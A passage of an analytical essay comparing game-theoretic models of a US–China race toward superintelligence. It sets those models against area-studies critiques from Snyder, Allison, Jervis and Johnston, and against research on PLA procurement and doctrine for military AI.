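The size of the numbers also matters. By the same calculation as for the two villages, a state should hold back even if it is only 12 percent sure that its rival will. If the 10 were a 3, the state would have to be more than 50 percent sure. The low threshold is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

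The same paper also describes a state that would race. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it does not build one, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival therefore builds, even though it is 80 percent sure that China will not, which is far more confidence than the payoff table requires for restraint. Verification might still change its decision, for instance by lowering the 20 percent to 5. The paper assumes that states care about the same things in both cases, but one set of numbers leads to restraint and the other to a race.

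### Four worlds and a 15 percent risk

Roussel and colleagues make the most explicit case for a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely and −*C* if there is a catastrophe, where *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the harm from losing control of a superintelligence. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states and *σ*, the uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. When *σ* is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

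In the model, only racing carries a risk of catastrophe, set at 15 percent. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing here is closer to developing AI with full precautions than to stopping. The 15 percent figure is a judgment, for which Roussel and colleagues cite a median forecast of about 5 percent for human extinction, surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad, and an older survey with an estimate of 31 percent for a bad or extremely bad result.

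These variables produce four worlds:

- In "preemption", the only stable outcome is a race.
- In "trust", mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.
- In "safe harmony", both states pause whatever the other does.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

The appendix gives formulas for the boundaries. For two equally capable states, let *r* be the risk from racing and let *B* = *r*/*σ*. Racing is the only stable outcome if

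*C* < *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))/(2*r*) − 1,

and pausing is the only stable outcome if

*C* > (1 − *r*)*W*(e^*B* − 1)/(2*r*) − 1,

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Between the two values, the states are in the world of trust. The table works out both boundaries for several sets of assumptions.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty *σ* | Risk from racing | Only a race is stable if *C* is below | Only a pause is stable if *C* is above |
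|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |

In the first row, a government that sets *C* at 2 considers a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe victory is good. If both states pause, each can expect 0.50, while a state that races alone can expect 0.45, so a mutual pause is stable. But a mutual race is stable too, because each state can expect 0.13 if both race and −0.06 if it pauses alone. By the same calculation as before, a state should pause only if it is more than 79 percent sure that its rival will. If *C* is 5, the threshold falls to 20 percent. If *C* stays at 2 but one state leads by 0.2 on the capability scale, the pair is in the world of subversion, and the leader's pause no longer gives the laggard enough reason to pause.

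When the risk falls from 15 to 5 percent, a government with *C* at 2 moves from trust to preemption, as one would expect when racing becomes safer. But a government with *C* at 6 moves from trust to safe harmony, so the lower risk makes a race impossible. The model causes this second result by using one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. When racing is only slightly dangerous, it is also only slightly faster, and a state that fears catastrophe enough sees no point in it. This result is therefore unreliable for anyone who thinks small safety cuts can add a lot of speed.

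Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, which would move the world toward a stable moratorium. They cite open letters by researchers, American opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence concerns Western countries, but the model gives both states the same *C*. The forecast needs a value of *C* for China, which has to come from research on what Chinese leaders believe.

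### When states can sabotage each other

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root of RAND models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds potential "wonder weapons" from AGI, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risk of catastrophe from misuse, misalignment or proliferation.

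Repeated play has the opposite effect in the work of Abraham and colleagues, where states can hold back because they fear losing later cooperation. Adding rounds to a game can favor either a race or a moratorium, depending on what the states can do to each other while they wait.

The threat of sabotage can also be an argument for restraint. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that a state close to controlling superintelligence would threaten every other state, so its rivals would disable the project first. Since each state expects this, none makes the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. Hendrycks and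 colleagues present MAIM as a description of the situation the great powers may soon be in and say they are not advocating attacks. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* applies the argument to both sides, suggesting that Washington might threaten Chinese data centers and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten American ones.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible attacks ranging from hacking and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centers or chip factories. As precedents, it cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear program in the Second World War. According to the paper, stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and stop it.

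Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 40 to a state, a sabotaged one is worth −20, and *d* is the probability that a rival notices the bid in time and stops it. The bid is worth making if 40(1 − *d*) is greater than 20*d*, so the threat of sabotage deters it only if *d* is above two-thirds. The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat against a state that may have nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think it might be, if it believed that a limited strike would not lead to a wider war.

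*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists beliefs that would give China a motive to act, including that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI automates AI research and that the winner could turn the lead into military dominance. A Chinese government that expected slow progress would have much less reason to risk a war over an American data center. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

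### Whether waiting makes anyone safer

A shared danger restrains a state only if the state can reduce it by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that it cannot and forecasts a race. The paper compares AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike succeeds with probability *π* and otherwise brings retaliation with damage *D*. If *I* is the cost of acting, a strike is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With *π* at 0.2 and *I* at 10, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises that threshold from 450 to 4,050, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the paper's AGI race, catastrophe is just as likely whether or not a state waits, so the harm it would do, however large, cancels out of the choice between racing and waiting.

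Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. But they argue that no government can be sure its opponent will race, and that a state's own choices affect what its opponent does.

Waiting also helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because safety research keeps advancing while development slows. Two firms can each change their speed of development at any time. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the disaster rate is constant, the forecast depends on two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, *α* is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how fast its rival's progress lowers them.

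Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the disaster rate stays at 0.3. The forecast then depends on the speed of safety research, because faster research makes waiting more useful. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. At 80 percent of that speed, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, and both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria. At 90 percent, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, and a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, though a government does not simply maximize profit.

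*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates the same effect in months. In its model of three AI laboratories, a year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. The model assumes that racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A shared rule would lengthen the transition to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If safety research did not reduce the danger, delay would only add months of exposure to it.

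### Where the disagreement lies

The table sets the models side by side, with the value or assumption that does most to decide each forecast.

| Model | Players | Decisive parameter | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | two states | gain from jumping ahead, compared with the shared cost | race if the gain is larger; otherwise race or restraint |
| Armstrong and colleagues | several teams | enmity, and how far cutting corners can replace skill | everyone builds, with less safety as either rises |
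| Emery-Xu and colleagues | two states | how reliably a small lead wins | safe development if low, cut corners if high |
| Racing view, as set out by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | two states | racing alone beats mutual restraint | race |
| Katzke and Futerman | two states | mutual restraint beats racing alone | race or restraint, depending on trust |
| Roussel and colleagues | two states | cost of catastrophe | race if low, either in the middle, pause if high |
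| Root | United States and China | whether catastrophic risk enters the payoffs | mutual sabotage without it; cooperation possible with it |
| MAIM, from Hendrycks and colleagues | rival states | chance that a rival sees and stops a bid | restraint if high |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | leader and rival | waiting does not reduce the danger | race |
| Fudenberg and Koh | two firms | disaster rate, compared with the speed of safety research | race if low, either in the middle, safe pace if high |
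| Gan | three laboratories | pull of the prize, and how much a month's delay reduces the danger | fast race unless a common rule binds everyone |

Several of these models agree when given the same inputs, so hawks and doves can use one another's equations without changing their own forecasts. Suppose a government thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than a rival's complete victory. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, *C* is then 0, and two equally matched states race in every row of the earlier table. Katzke and Futerman's survival example makes the same assumption and also ends in a race. Now suppose the government considers a catastrophe much worse than defeat and thinks restraint would help prevent it. Cooperation then becomes possible in Root's game, and mutual restraint becomes stable in the 2025 RAND model.

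Mathematics cannot say which government is the real one, or which outcome the states will reach when two are stable.

Modelers reply that finding the decisive parameter is useful in itself. Roussel and colleagues consider it an advantage that their model quantifies how bad a catastrophe must seem before a pause serves a state's interests. Analysts can then look for specific evidence, such as signs that a leadership fears losing control of AI more than it fears American supremacy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) identifies another test. Between equally capable countries, a deal to limit AI holds only if the head start a cheater would need to gain a decisive advantage is long enough. Negotiators can ask how long that head start is and how soon inspectors would notice the cheating.

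A model can also show that a policy targets the wrong parameter. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster.

The reply is weaker where the models disagree about the direction of a parameter's effect, as they do with secrecy. For Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals generally raises the danger. For Fudenberg and Koh, hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to keep, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can use information only to judge how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can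 also use it to punish cheating. An adviser deciding whether Washington should reveal its progress to Beijing would first have to judge which game better describes the two governments.

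## What do area specialists say the models leave out, and how do modellers reply?

Choosing the right game to model two governments requires knowing something about them, and critics have complained since the Cold War that modelers skip this step. Some critics were country specialists, and others studied bureaucracies or psychology.

### Whose preferences?

In the 1970s American planners worked out options for a limited nuclear war, assuming that if deterrence failed, both sides would choose targets and weapons that limited the damage. Jack Snyder (1977), in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a study for RAND, argued that mutual restraint conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, which came from Soviet history, institutions and politics. Soviet leaders might prefer to limit the damage on their own, for instance by destroying American missiles in their silos. Snyder was partly criticising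 game theory, which he complained tended to turn opponents into "generic strategists" who were "culture-free and preconception free" (quoted in Echevarria, 2013, *Strategic Culture*). A model would forecast a limited war only if the analyst gave the Soviet Union a higher payoff for answering a limited strike in kind than for attacking American forces.

Ken Booth, a British scholar of strategy, called the habit behind mirror-imaging "ethnocentrism" in his book *Strategy and Ethnocentrism*. Ethnocentric strategists may not realize they have assumed anything about the enemy's preferences, so asking them to check their assumptions doesn't help much.

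Modellers reply that the analyst is at fault. *Explaining the Long Peace* describes game theory as a logical system, and a logical system can't supply facts about Moscow. A game theorist writing on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, goes further and says that nobody, including psychologists and neuroscientists, knows where preferences come from. Game theorists at least write down their assumptions, where critics can challenge them. For example, a reader who doubts that Beijing prefers mutual restraint to racing alone can see exactly which of Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for an AI race to dispute.

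Modellers can fairly reply that a specialist who predicts that Beijing will race also assumes something about what Beijing wants, often without saying so. But writing down a payoff doesn't make it accurate, and the fear of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assigned to China is still uncertain.

Snyder's evidence didn't settle what the Soviet payoffs were either. Snyder gave three caveats: the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, even deep beliefs could slowly change, and the temptations and constraints of a crisis might influence Soviet leaders independently of doctrine. The last is a large concession to the modelers, whose method is designed to analyze such temptations and constraints. Country research had given planners reason to doubt one forecast but no confident forecast to replace it.

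### One state, many decision makers

Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors makes government policy, and that analysts go wrong when they treat it as one rational decision maker. He applied three models to the American blockade of Cuba in 1962. The first treats the United States as a single strategist, weighing the problem of the Soviet missiles against American values and capabilities. The second concerns organizations, whose routines limit what leaders can choose and what happens after they choose it. The third concerns bargaining among officials, who tend to "stand where they sit", as the National War College's *Theories and Models of Decision Making* puts it, meaning they take positions that suit their offices.

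Routines can lead a state to act in ways a strategist would not choose. In Cuba, Soviet crews laid out missile sites much as they did at home and left them largely without camouflage, although a strategist who wanted to surprise Washington would have hidden them. American analysts recognized the sites in aerial photographs.

Domestic politics can also settle a military question before strategists consider it. In 1928 France cut conscription to one year because parties of the center and left feared that long-serving troops would side with their generals against the republic. The decision had little to do with Germany. French officers believed that one-year conscripts were only good for defense, so they planned a defensive war, even though the German army had successfully used reservists to attack in 1914. An analyst who modeled France as one actor choosing its best reply to Germany would have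 missed both the parties' fear and the officers' belief.

The IAPS essay on deterrence openly makes the same simplification for AI. It treats the United States and China as "unified actors making coherent decisions", which it calls somewhat accurate for China. It acknowledges that independent companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, but argues that Washington would probably take more control if China began sabotaging American AI projects. That may be true, but China would have to decide whether to attack before Washington took more control, while it was still trying to judge the intentions of several companies as well as a government.

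The assumption affects the essay's numbers. The essay gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, the essay gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out enough sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. Whether the United States would back down depends heavily on its domestic politics, and the essay mentions that hawks might defeat those who wanted to negotiate. If someone thought the hawks were likely to win and lowered the chance of backing down to 40 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 17 percent.

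Modelers can respond by adding the missing actors. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, with a shared cost of 25, a state should hold back only if it is more than 64 percent sure that its rival will. If Washington treats China as one actor and is 90 percent sure that its leaders will choose restraint, Washington should hold back too. But if Washington also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a Chinese company or part of the military would accelerate anyway, the chance that China as a whole holds back falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, and Washington should race. So formal models can include Allison's point, and doing so can reverse their forecasts. Modelers still need someone who knows how much control Beijing has over its companies and armed forces to estimate the 30 percent.

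Allison's alternatives have problems of their own. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 revision, which Allison wrote with Philip Zelikow, and thought it neither explained the crisis nor fixed some of the original's conceptual problems. The organizational and bureaucratic models also need information about routines and office politics, which secretive governments hide. Historians can often get this information decades later, but forecasters need it before the decision is made.

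### Misreading the other side

Even a correct account of both governments' preferences can give a wrong forecast if the governments misjudge each other. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the best-known case for this in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), using psychology and diplomatic history. He argued that leaders fit new information into what they already believe, and that they tend to see a rival's behavior as more centralized and planned than it is. The second error worsens the problem Allison described, because a leader who thinks of the rival as one actor may mistake a reckless company's project for state policy.

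Analysts make such errors too. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), American analysts in the early Cold War routinely assumed that Soviet leaders shared their inclinations, so they persistently misjudged the threat.

The IAPS essay gives examples of how China and the United States could misjudge each other on AI. Influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, American progress could take China by surprise. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might mistake a serious Chinese threat of sabotage for a bluff.

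Jervis did not oppose game theory, and Walt lists his 1978 article on the security dilemma as a prominent example of proto-game theory. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Later modelers built uncertainty about the other side into the mathematics. In most of their models, actors revise their beliefs using Bayes's rule, a formula for how much new evidence should change a probability.

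Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to be racing or holding back, and then sees a huge data center going up in China. If a racing government would build it with probability 0.9 and a restrained one with probability 0.6, perhaps to run everyday services, the chance of restraint should fall from 50 to 40 percent. An analyst who thinks hardly anyone would build on that scale except to race might put the second probability at 0.1, and the chance of restraint would then fall to 10 percent. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly but assume different things about what Chinese data centers are for, which a specialist in Chinese industry could help judge.

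A model can easily represent this kind of misperception as a wrong probability. The kind Jervis described is harder to model, because leaders who bend the evidence to fit their beliefs aren't following Bayes's rule. Walt points out that the rule is a principle of probability and that many experiments show people don't revise their beliefs this way. A model that relies on the rule can be consistent and still give false predictions.

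Adding uncertainty also tends to increase the number of possible outcomes. R. Harrison Wagner's 1992 model of misperception has a challenger who doesn't know whether a defender is willing to retaliate, and who has two chances to test it. In one equilibrium, a strong defender always retaliates the first time and a weak one only occasionally, and the challenger is then more likely to hold back the second time. Barry O'Neill found another equilibrium in the same model, where neither kind of defender retaliates the first time and the challenger always goes ahead the second time. Modelers often rule out some equilibria by adopting a stricter definition of rational behavior, but the forecast may then depend on which definition they chose. They can therefore answer the criticism that they ignore misperception, though often by giving up a definite forecast.

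### Explaining anything afterwards

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro criticized the rational-choice theory of voting and thought its faults were typical of rational-choice work. In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), they complained that whenever a prediction failed, modelers changed their assumptions about goals, information or attitudes to risk, until it was hard to name any behavior that no version of the theory could explain. They wanted modelers to name a credible rival explanation in advance and to say what result would count against the model.

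Walt made a similar complaint about security studies after judging some of the most admired formal work by its consistency, originality and fit with evidence. He credited the modelers with consistency. Robert Powell, for example, had shown that the standard assumptions don't imply, as many people thought, that the more resolute state always prevails in a nuclear crisis. But Walt found that recent models had produced comparatively few new hypotheses, and that nobody had carefully tested most of them. He also argued that good theory doesn't require mathematics, since Darwin explained natural selection without axioms. Walt did not compare formal models with other methods, so his verdict is no reason to think that area studies had a better record.

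James Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, admitted there was a "kernel of truth" in Green and Shapiro's charges, because modelers had developed their theories much further than they had tested them. But he defended revising a failed model, because modelers always have to add assumptions about actors' goals, information and constraints to thin rationality, and when a prediction fails, one of those assumptions is probably wrong. Johnson also argued that scholars can judge a research tradition only against a rival, and that Green and Shapiro had not offered one. Research on political culture was an obvious candidate, but researchers in that field had doubts about their own explanations.

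One of Johnson's examples shows both the appeal and the weakness of this defense. Green and a co-author had studied white Americans' opposition to court-ordered busing, which sent children to schools in other neighborhoods to end racial segregation. Self-interest had little effect on people's opinions of busing but a significant effect on who joined protests. Johnson suggested that rational people might still oppose busing when it didn't affect them, because giving an opinion in a survey takes little effort and may impress friends and family, and because they may fear that the government will interfere with them next. These reasons are plausible, but Johnson only sketched them, and did so after the results were in, so they do little to answer the complaint about explanations made up afterwards.

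Some modelers also defend their models as useful fictions, a view that Paul MacDonald discussed in *Useful Fiction or Miracle Maker* (2003). They judge a model only by its predictions, so they don't mind that no leader makes decisions the way the model describes.

The useful-fiction defense works best where forecasters can check many predictions. If a pricing model has been right about thousands of sales, people have some reason to trust it, however odd its assumptions. Nobody can check a model of the race to AGI this way, because the race will probably happen only once. Until it does, the main reason to believe such a model is that its assumptions resemble the two governments, and people who call the model a fiction can't use that reason to defend it.

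Modellers have tried to improve the testing. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) showed that ordinary statistical methods can misrepresent strategic behavior because they assume the wrong mathematical form for it. For example, as a state becomes stronger, it may at first get into more wars because it makes more demands, then fewer because its rivals give in. Researchers using a method that assumes a steady rise or fall could find no effect and wrongly reject a correct model. This explains some of the weak evidence for game-theoretic models but doesn't provide the missing evidence, so the objection still stands for the AI race models.

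### The same faults in explanations from culture

Country specialists who explain a decision by strategic culture face many of the same objections. The first is circularity. Snyder had defined culture to include a national community's "patterns of habitual behavior", and Booth's later definition of strategic culture covered a nation's behavior and even its achievements. An analyst who decides that Soviet strategic culture is offensive because the Soviet Union keeps buying offensive weapons, and then explains the purchases by the culture, has only repeated the observation. Echevarria notes that scholars have also counted geography, climate, technology and political structures as parts of strategic culture, which leaves few other causes to compare it with. By 1990 Snyder was criticizing the use of the concept to predict what states would do and to justify particular defense policies.

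*Strategic culture as context* (Colin Gray, 1999) defended the broad definition. Gray, who had helped to found this line of research, argued that people and institutions carry their culture into everything they do, and that separating culture from behavior is like a doctor treating the body and mind as entirely separate. In Gray's example, Germans cannot help acting under the constraints of German strategic culture, even when circumstances stop them from following its preferences. Gray admitted that some early work, Gray's included, could look "perilously tautological", and said that culture provides context for understanding behavior but does not cause it.

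A forecaster needs more than that, though it may be enough for a historian. If Germans express their culture both when they follow its preferences and when they don't, no German decision could show that the analyst had misunderstood it. Green and Shapiro found the same fault in rational choice, where a hidden payoff plays the role that culture plays here.

Cultural explanations can also treat a nation as uniform, which is the problem Allison raised. In 2002 the writer Robert Kagan wrote that "Americans are from Mars and Europeans are from Venus", meaning that Americans were more comfortable with military force than Europeans. Echevarria thinks this was perhaps true of the George W. Bush administration, but not of the ones immediately before and after it.

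In *Caveat Emptor*, a talk on the uses and dangers of the concept of strategic culture, Iain Johnston (2023) finds elements of at least three strategic cultures in China. The first, with roots in Maoism and Leninism, is a belief in constant struggle in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The second is a more ordinary power politics, in which national interests conflict but some are shared. The third is a belief that trade and international institutions will keep conflict under control. An analyst who picks the first will forecast an AI race, while one who picks the third will forecast an agreement. To forecast well, an analyst has to know which one the decision-makers hold.

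Johnston also warns of the opposite of mirror-imaging, "maximum difference imaging", in which analysts assume that foreigners must think differently. He considers the United States and China especially prone to it. Many Americans believe the Chinese excel at long-term strategy and deception, and Henry Kissinger compared Chinese strategy to the board game *weiqi*, or Go. Many Chinese see Americans as bent on domination and their own country as inherently peaceful, even speaking of China's "peace genes". Johnston advises analysts to describe the strategic culture of China's current decision makers and to avoid the phrase "Chinese strategic culture", because the dominant view in China can change and may resemble the analysts' own.

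### Johnston's test on Ming China

Johnston proposes to avoid circularity by measuring strategic culture separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain, then comparing it with other possible causes. Johnston reduces strategic culture to a few beliefs about how common conflict is in human affairs, whether one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. These beliefs should produce a ranking of strategies that analysts can look for in what people wrote. Even if they find one, military routines, domestic opposition, a leader's personality or the enemy's actions may better explain what the state did.

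In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Johnston tried this on the Ming dynasty's strategy against the Mongols between 1368 and 1644. Johnston first looked for a strategic culture in the Seven Military Classics, which formed the core of Chinese military education from the eleventh century. If the texts had ranked strategies differently from one another, Johnston would have concluded there was no single strategic culture. Johnston then looked for the same ranking in the advice Ming officials gave about the Mongols, and then in what the dynasty did.

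Johnston found that the practical advice in the Chinese texts he studied assumed that conflict was constant and that security meant defeating the enemy. The texts also expressed the Confucian values that many scholars had thought made China reluctant to use force, but mostly as an ideal with little connection to this advice. The advice ranked attack above defense, and defense above accommodation. It also called for flexibility, so a state should buy time when weak and attack when strong. The Ming did tend to act more aggressively when they were stronger, and their strategists often described peace treaties as temporary fixes.

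Some of this depends on how Johnston classified the advice. The offensive category included "active defense", which covered attacks on Mongols who were raiding inside Ming territory, though most people would call that defense. Johnston also treated advice to hold back as a response to military weakness, without considering that Chinese political preferences may have kept the armies weak.

Other scholars who reject the peaceful image disagree about what should replace it. In *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, Stevens (2026) uses the same classics and finds a culture that is defensive in strategy and offensive in tactics. In *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics*, Ford (2016) thinks the culture's key trait is a realistic weighing of drawbacks and opportunities. On Johnston's account, China should become more aggressive as it grows stronger, while on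 Stevens's it may strike hard in a dispute without having wider ambitions.

A larger problem, which Johnston acknowledges, is that rulers whose culture teaches them to attack when strong and wait when weak would behave much like the states in a simple model where every state does so. Yuan-kang Wang, another political scientist, later studied the Song and Ming dynasties and concluded that the balance of power had driven their policies, with Confucianism serving mainly as a justification. It is hard to tell from the Ming record alone whether Johnston or Wang is right.

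To tell the two explanations apart, Johnston looked for a period in which their predictions differed. In the 1980s and 1990s China faced fewer threats than at any time since 1949 and was joining the world economy, yet its strategists kept the same hard view of conflict. Johnston took this as evidence that the view came more from inherited ideas than from China's circumstances. This is good evidence of what the strategists believed but weaker evidence that their beliefs determined what China did, because China was also becoming more powerful, and the simple model predicts that a rising state will become more assertive whatever its strategists believe.

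## What does country research show about how China and Russia decide on military AI?

Johnston studied Ming records, but researchers can also study how the Chinese and Russian armed forces choose weapons today. They read military journals and newspapers, collect procurement notices and, in Russia's case, examine the insides of captured drones. Their findings bear on what modelers had to assume, such as how much a government would mind coming second and who in the state makes the decision.

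### How Chinese strategists see the United States

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, all those in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Most of the writers were military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts or academics. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other foreign countries combined.

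The writers treated the United States as a benchmark, a model to copy and a reason to worry, and they usually concluded that China was behind. Few of them wrote about military AI before 2015. Then the United States announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The White House published two AI plans the same year, and China published its own in July 2017. Some analysts thought the Chinese plan closely resembled the American ones, though China had AI programs before 2016.

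Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in 2016 that with intelligent warfare, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up." According to the notes to *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, he held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

A fear like Hu's could lower *B*, the value of coming second in the 2025 RAND model. With the numbers used earlier (*A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3), a state gains 16 by jumping ahead. If its leaders think the loser can never catch up, they might put *B* at 0, which would raise the gain to 20. With a shared cost of 18, that change alone turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. But Hu was writing about military command systems, and a general may fear falling behind in those without thinking the same about AGI.

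The Lancaster study also casts doubt on the assumption that each state chooses without seeing the other's choice, because Chinese strategists watch American programs and respond to them. If Washington visibly held back first, Beijing's best reply would be to hold back too if the shared cost were 25, but to accelerate if it were 10. The study ends with the hope that China might copy American restraint in military AI, which makes sense only in the case where the shared cost is 25.

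The sample favors enthusiasts, since people who doubt that AI matters to armies seldom write articles about it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were rare exceptions, warning that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder." Some writers worked for organizations that stood to gain from new programs. Wang Li, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up," worked for the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of military electronics. None of the articles gives the PLA's official position.

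### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, describes how the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a doctrinal text from China's National Defense University, made "intelligentized warfare" its main idea of future conflict. This is warfare that depends on AI, autonomous systems and large amounts of data. The army may not put its doctrine into practice, so researchers also look at what it tries to buy.

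In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used a language model to translate them, and then reviewed a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text.

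The PLA asked for software to track ships and submarines, combine data from different sensors, and predict social unrest and political tensions from news and social media. It also asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were fairly small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is experimenting widely and doesn't expect every project to succeed.

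A model in which the state makes a single choice between baseline and acceleration poorly describes how China decides on military AI. Many low-cost trials can produce thousands of documents, so the documents don't necessarily show that China would give up much to get ahead.

Most of the targeting requests in the report were for finding, identifying and tracking targets. This is weak evidence that the PLA leaves the decision to fire to people, because Probasco and colleagues set aside most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later work and had no classified documents. Their *Foreign Affairs* article on PLA procurement, which The Decoder summarizes in *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, reports that the PLA is developing drone swarms that can identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on their own.

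A request doesn't show that anyone delivered a working system. CSET also collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organizations in the same two years. These show that the army did hire suppliers, but a supplier can still fail, and the army can decide not to use what it gets. The requests are also hard for outsiders to check, because they are no longer online and the report doesn't cite them individually.

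Requests for forecasting software may matter most for a game-theoretic model, because the software affects how Beijing will judge what Washington is about to do. In the RAND model with a shared cost of 25, Beijing races if it puts the chance of American restraint below 64 percent, so a program that wrongly lowered its estimate from 70 to 60 percent would lead it to race. Bresnick and colleagues warn that armies may be tempted to plant false signals in public data to fool each other's software.

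### Advice from machines, decisions by people

Many armies want software that helps commanders make decisions. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has an extra reason to want it because it doubts its own officers' judgment. The PLA's procurement requests show demand for such software, but the evidence for this motive comes from other sources.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, studied the military's public messaging by searching more than 145,000 articles published from January 2018 to June 2026 in *PLA Daily*. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces under Xi Jinping's chairmanship. Articles that explicitly gave human commanders the final decision or responsibility when using AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the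 share that insisted on human authority grew only from about 5 to 6 percent.

Lim counted phrases rather than interpreting each article. The newspaper prints nothing without official permission, so the counts show what the army is willing to commit to in public, which may differ from what its officers privately believe.

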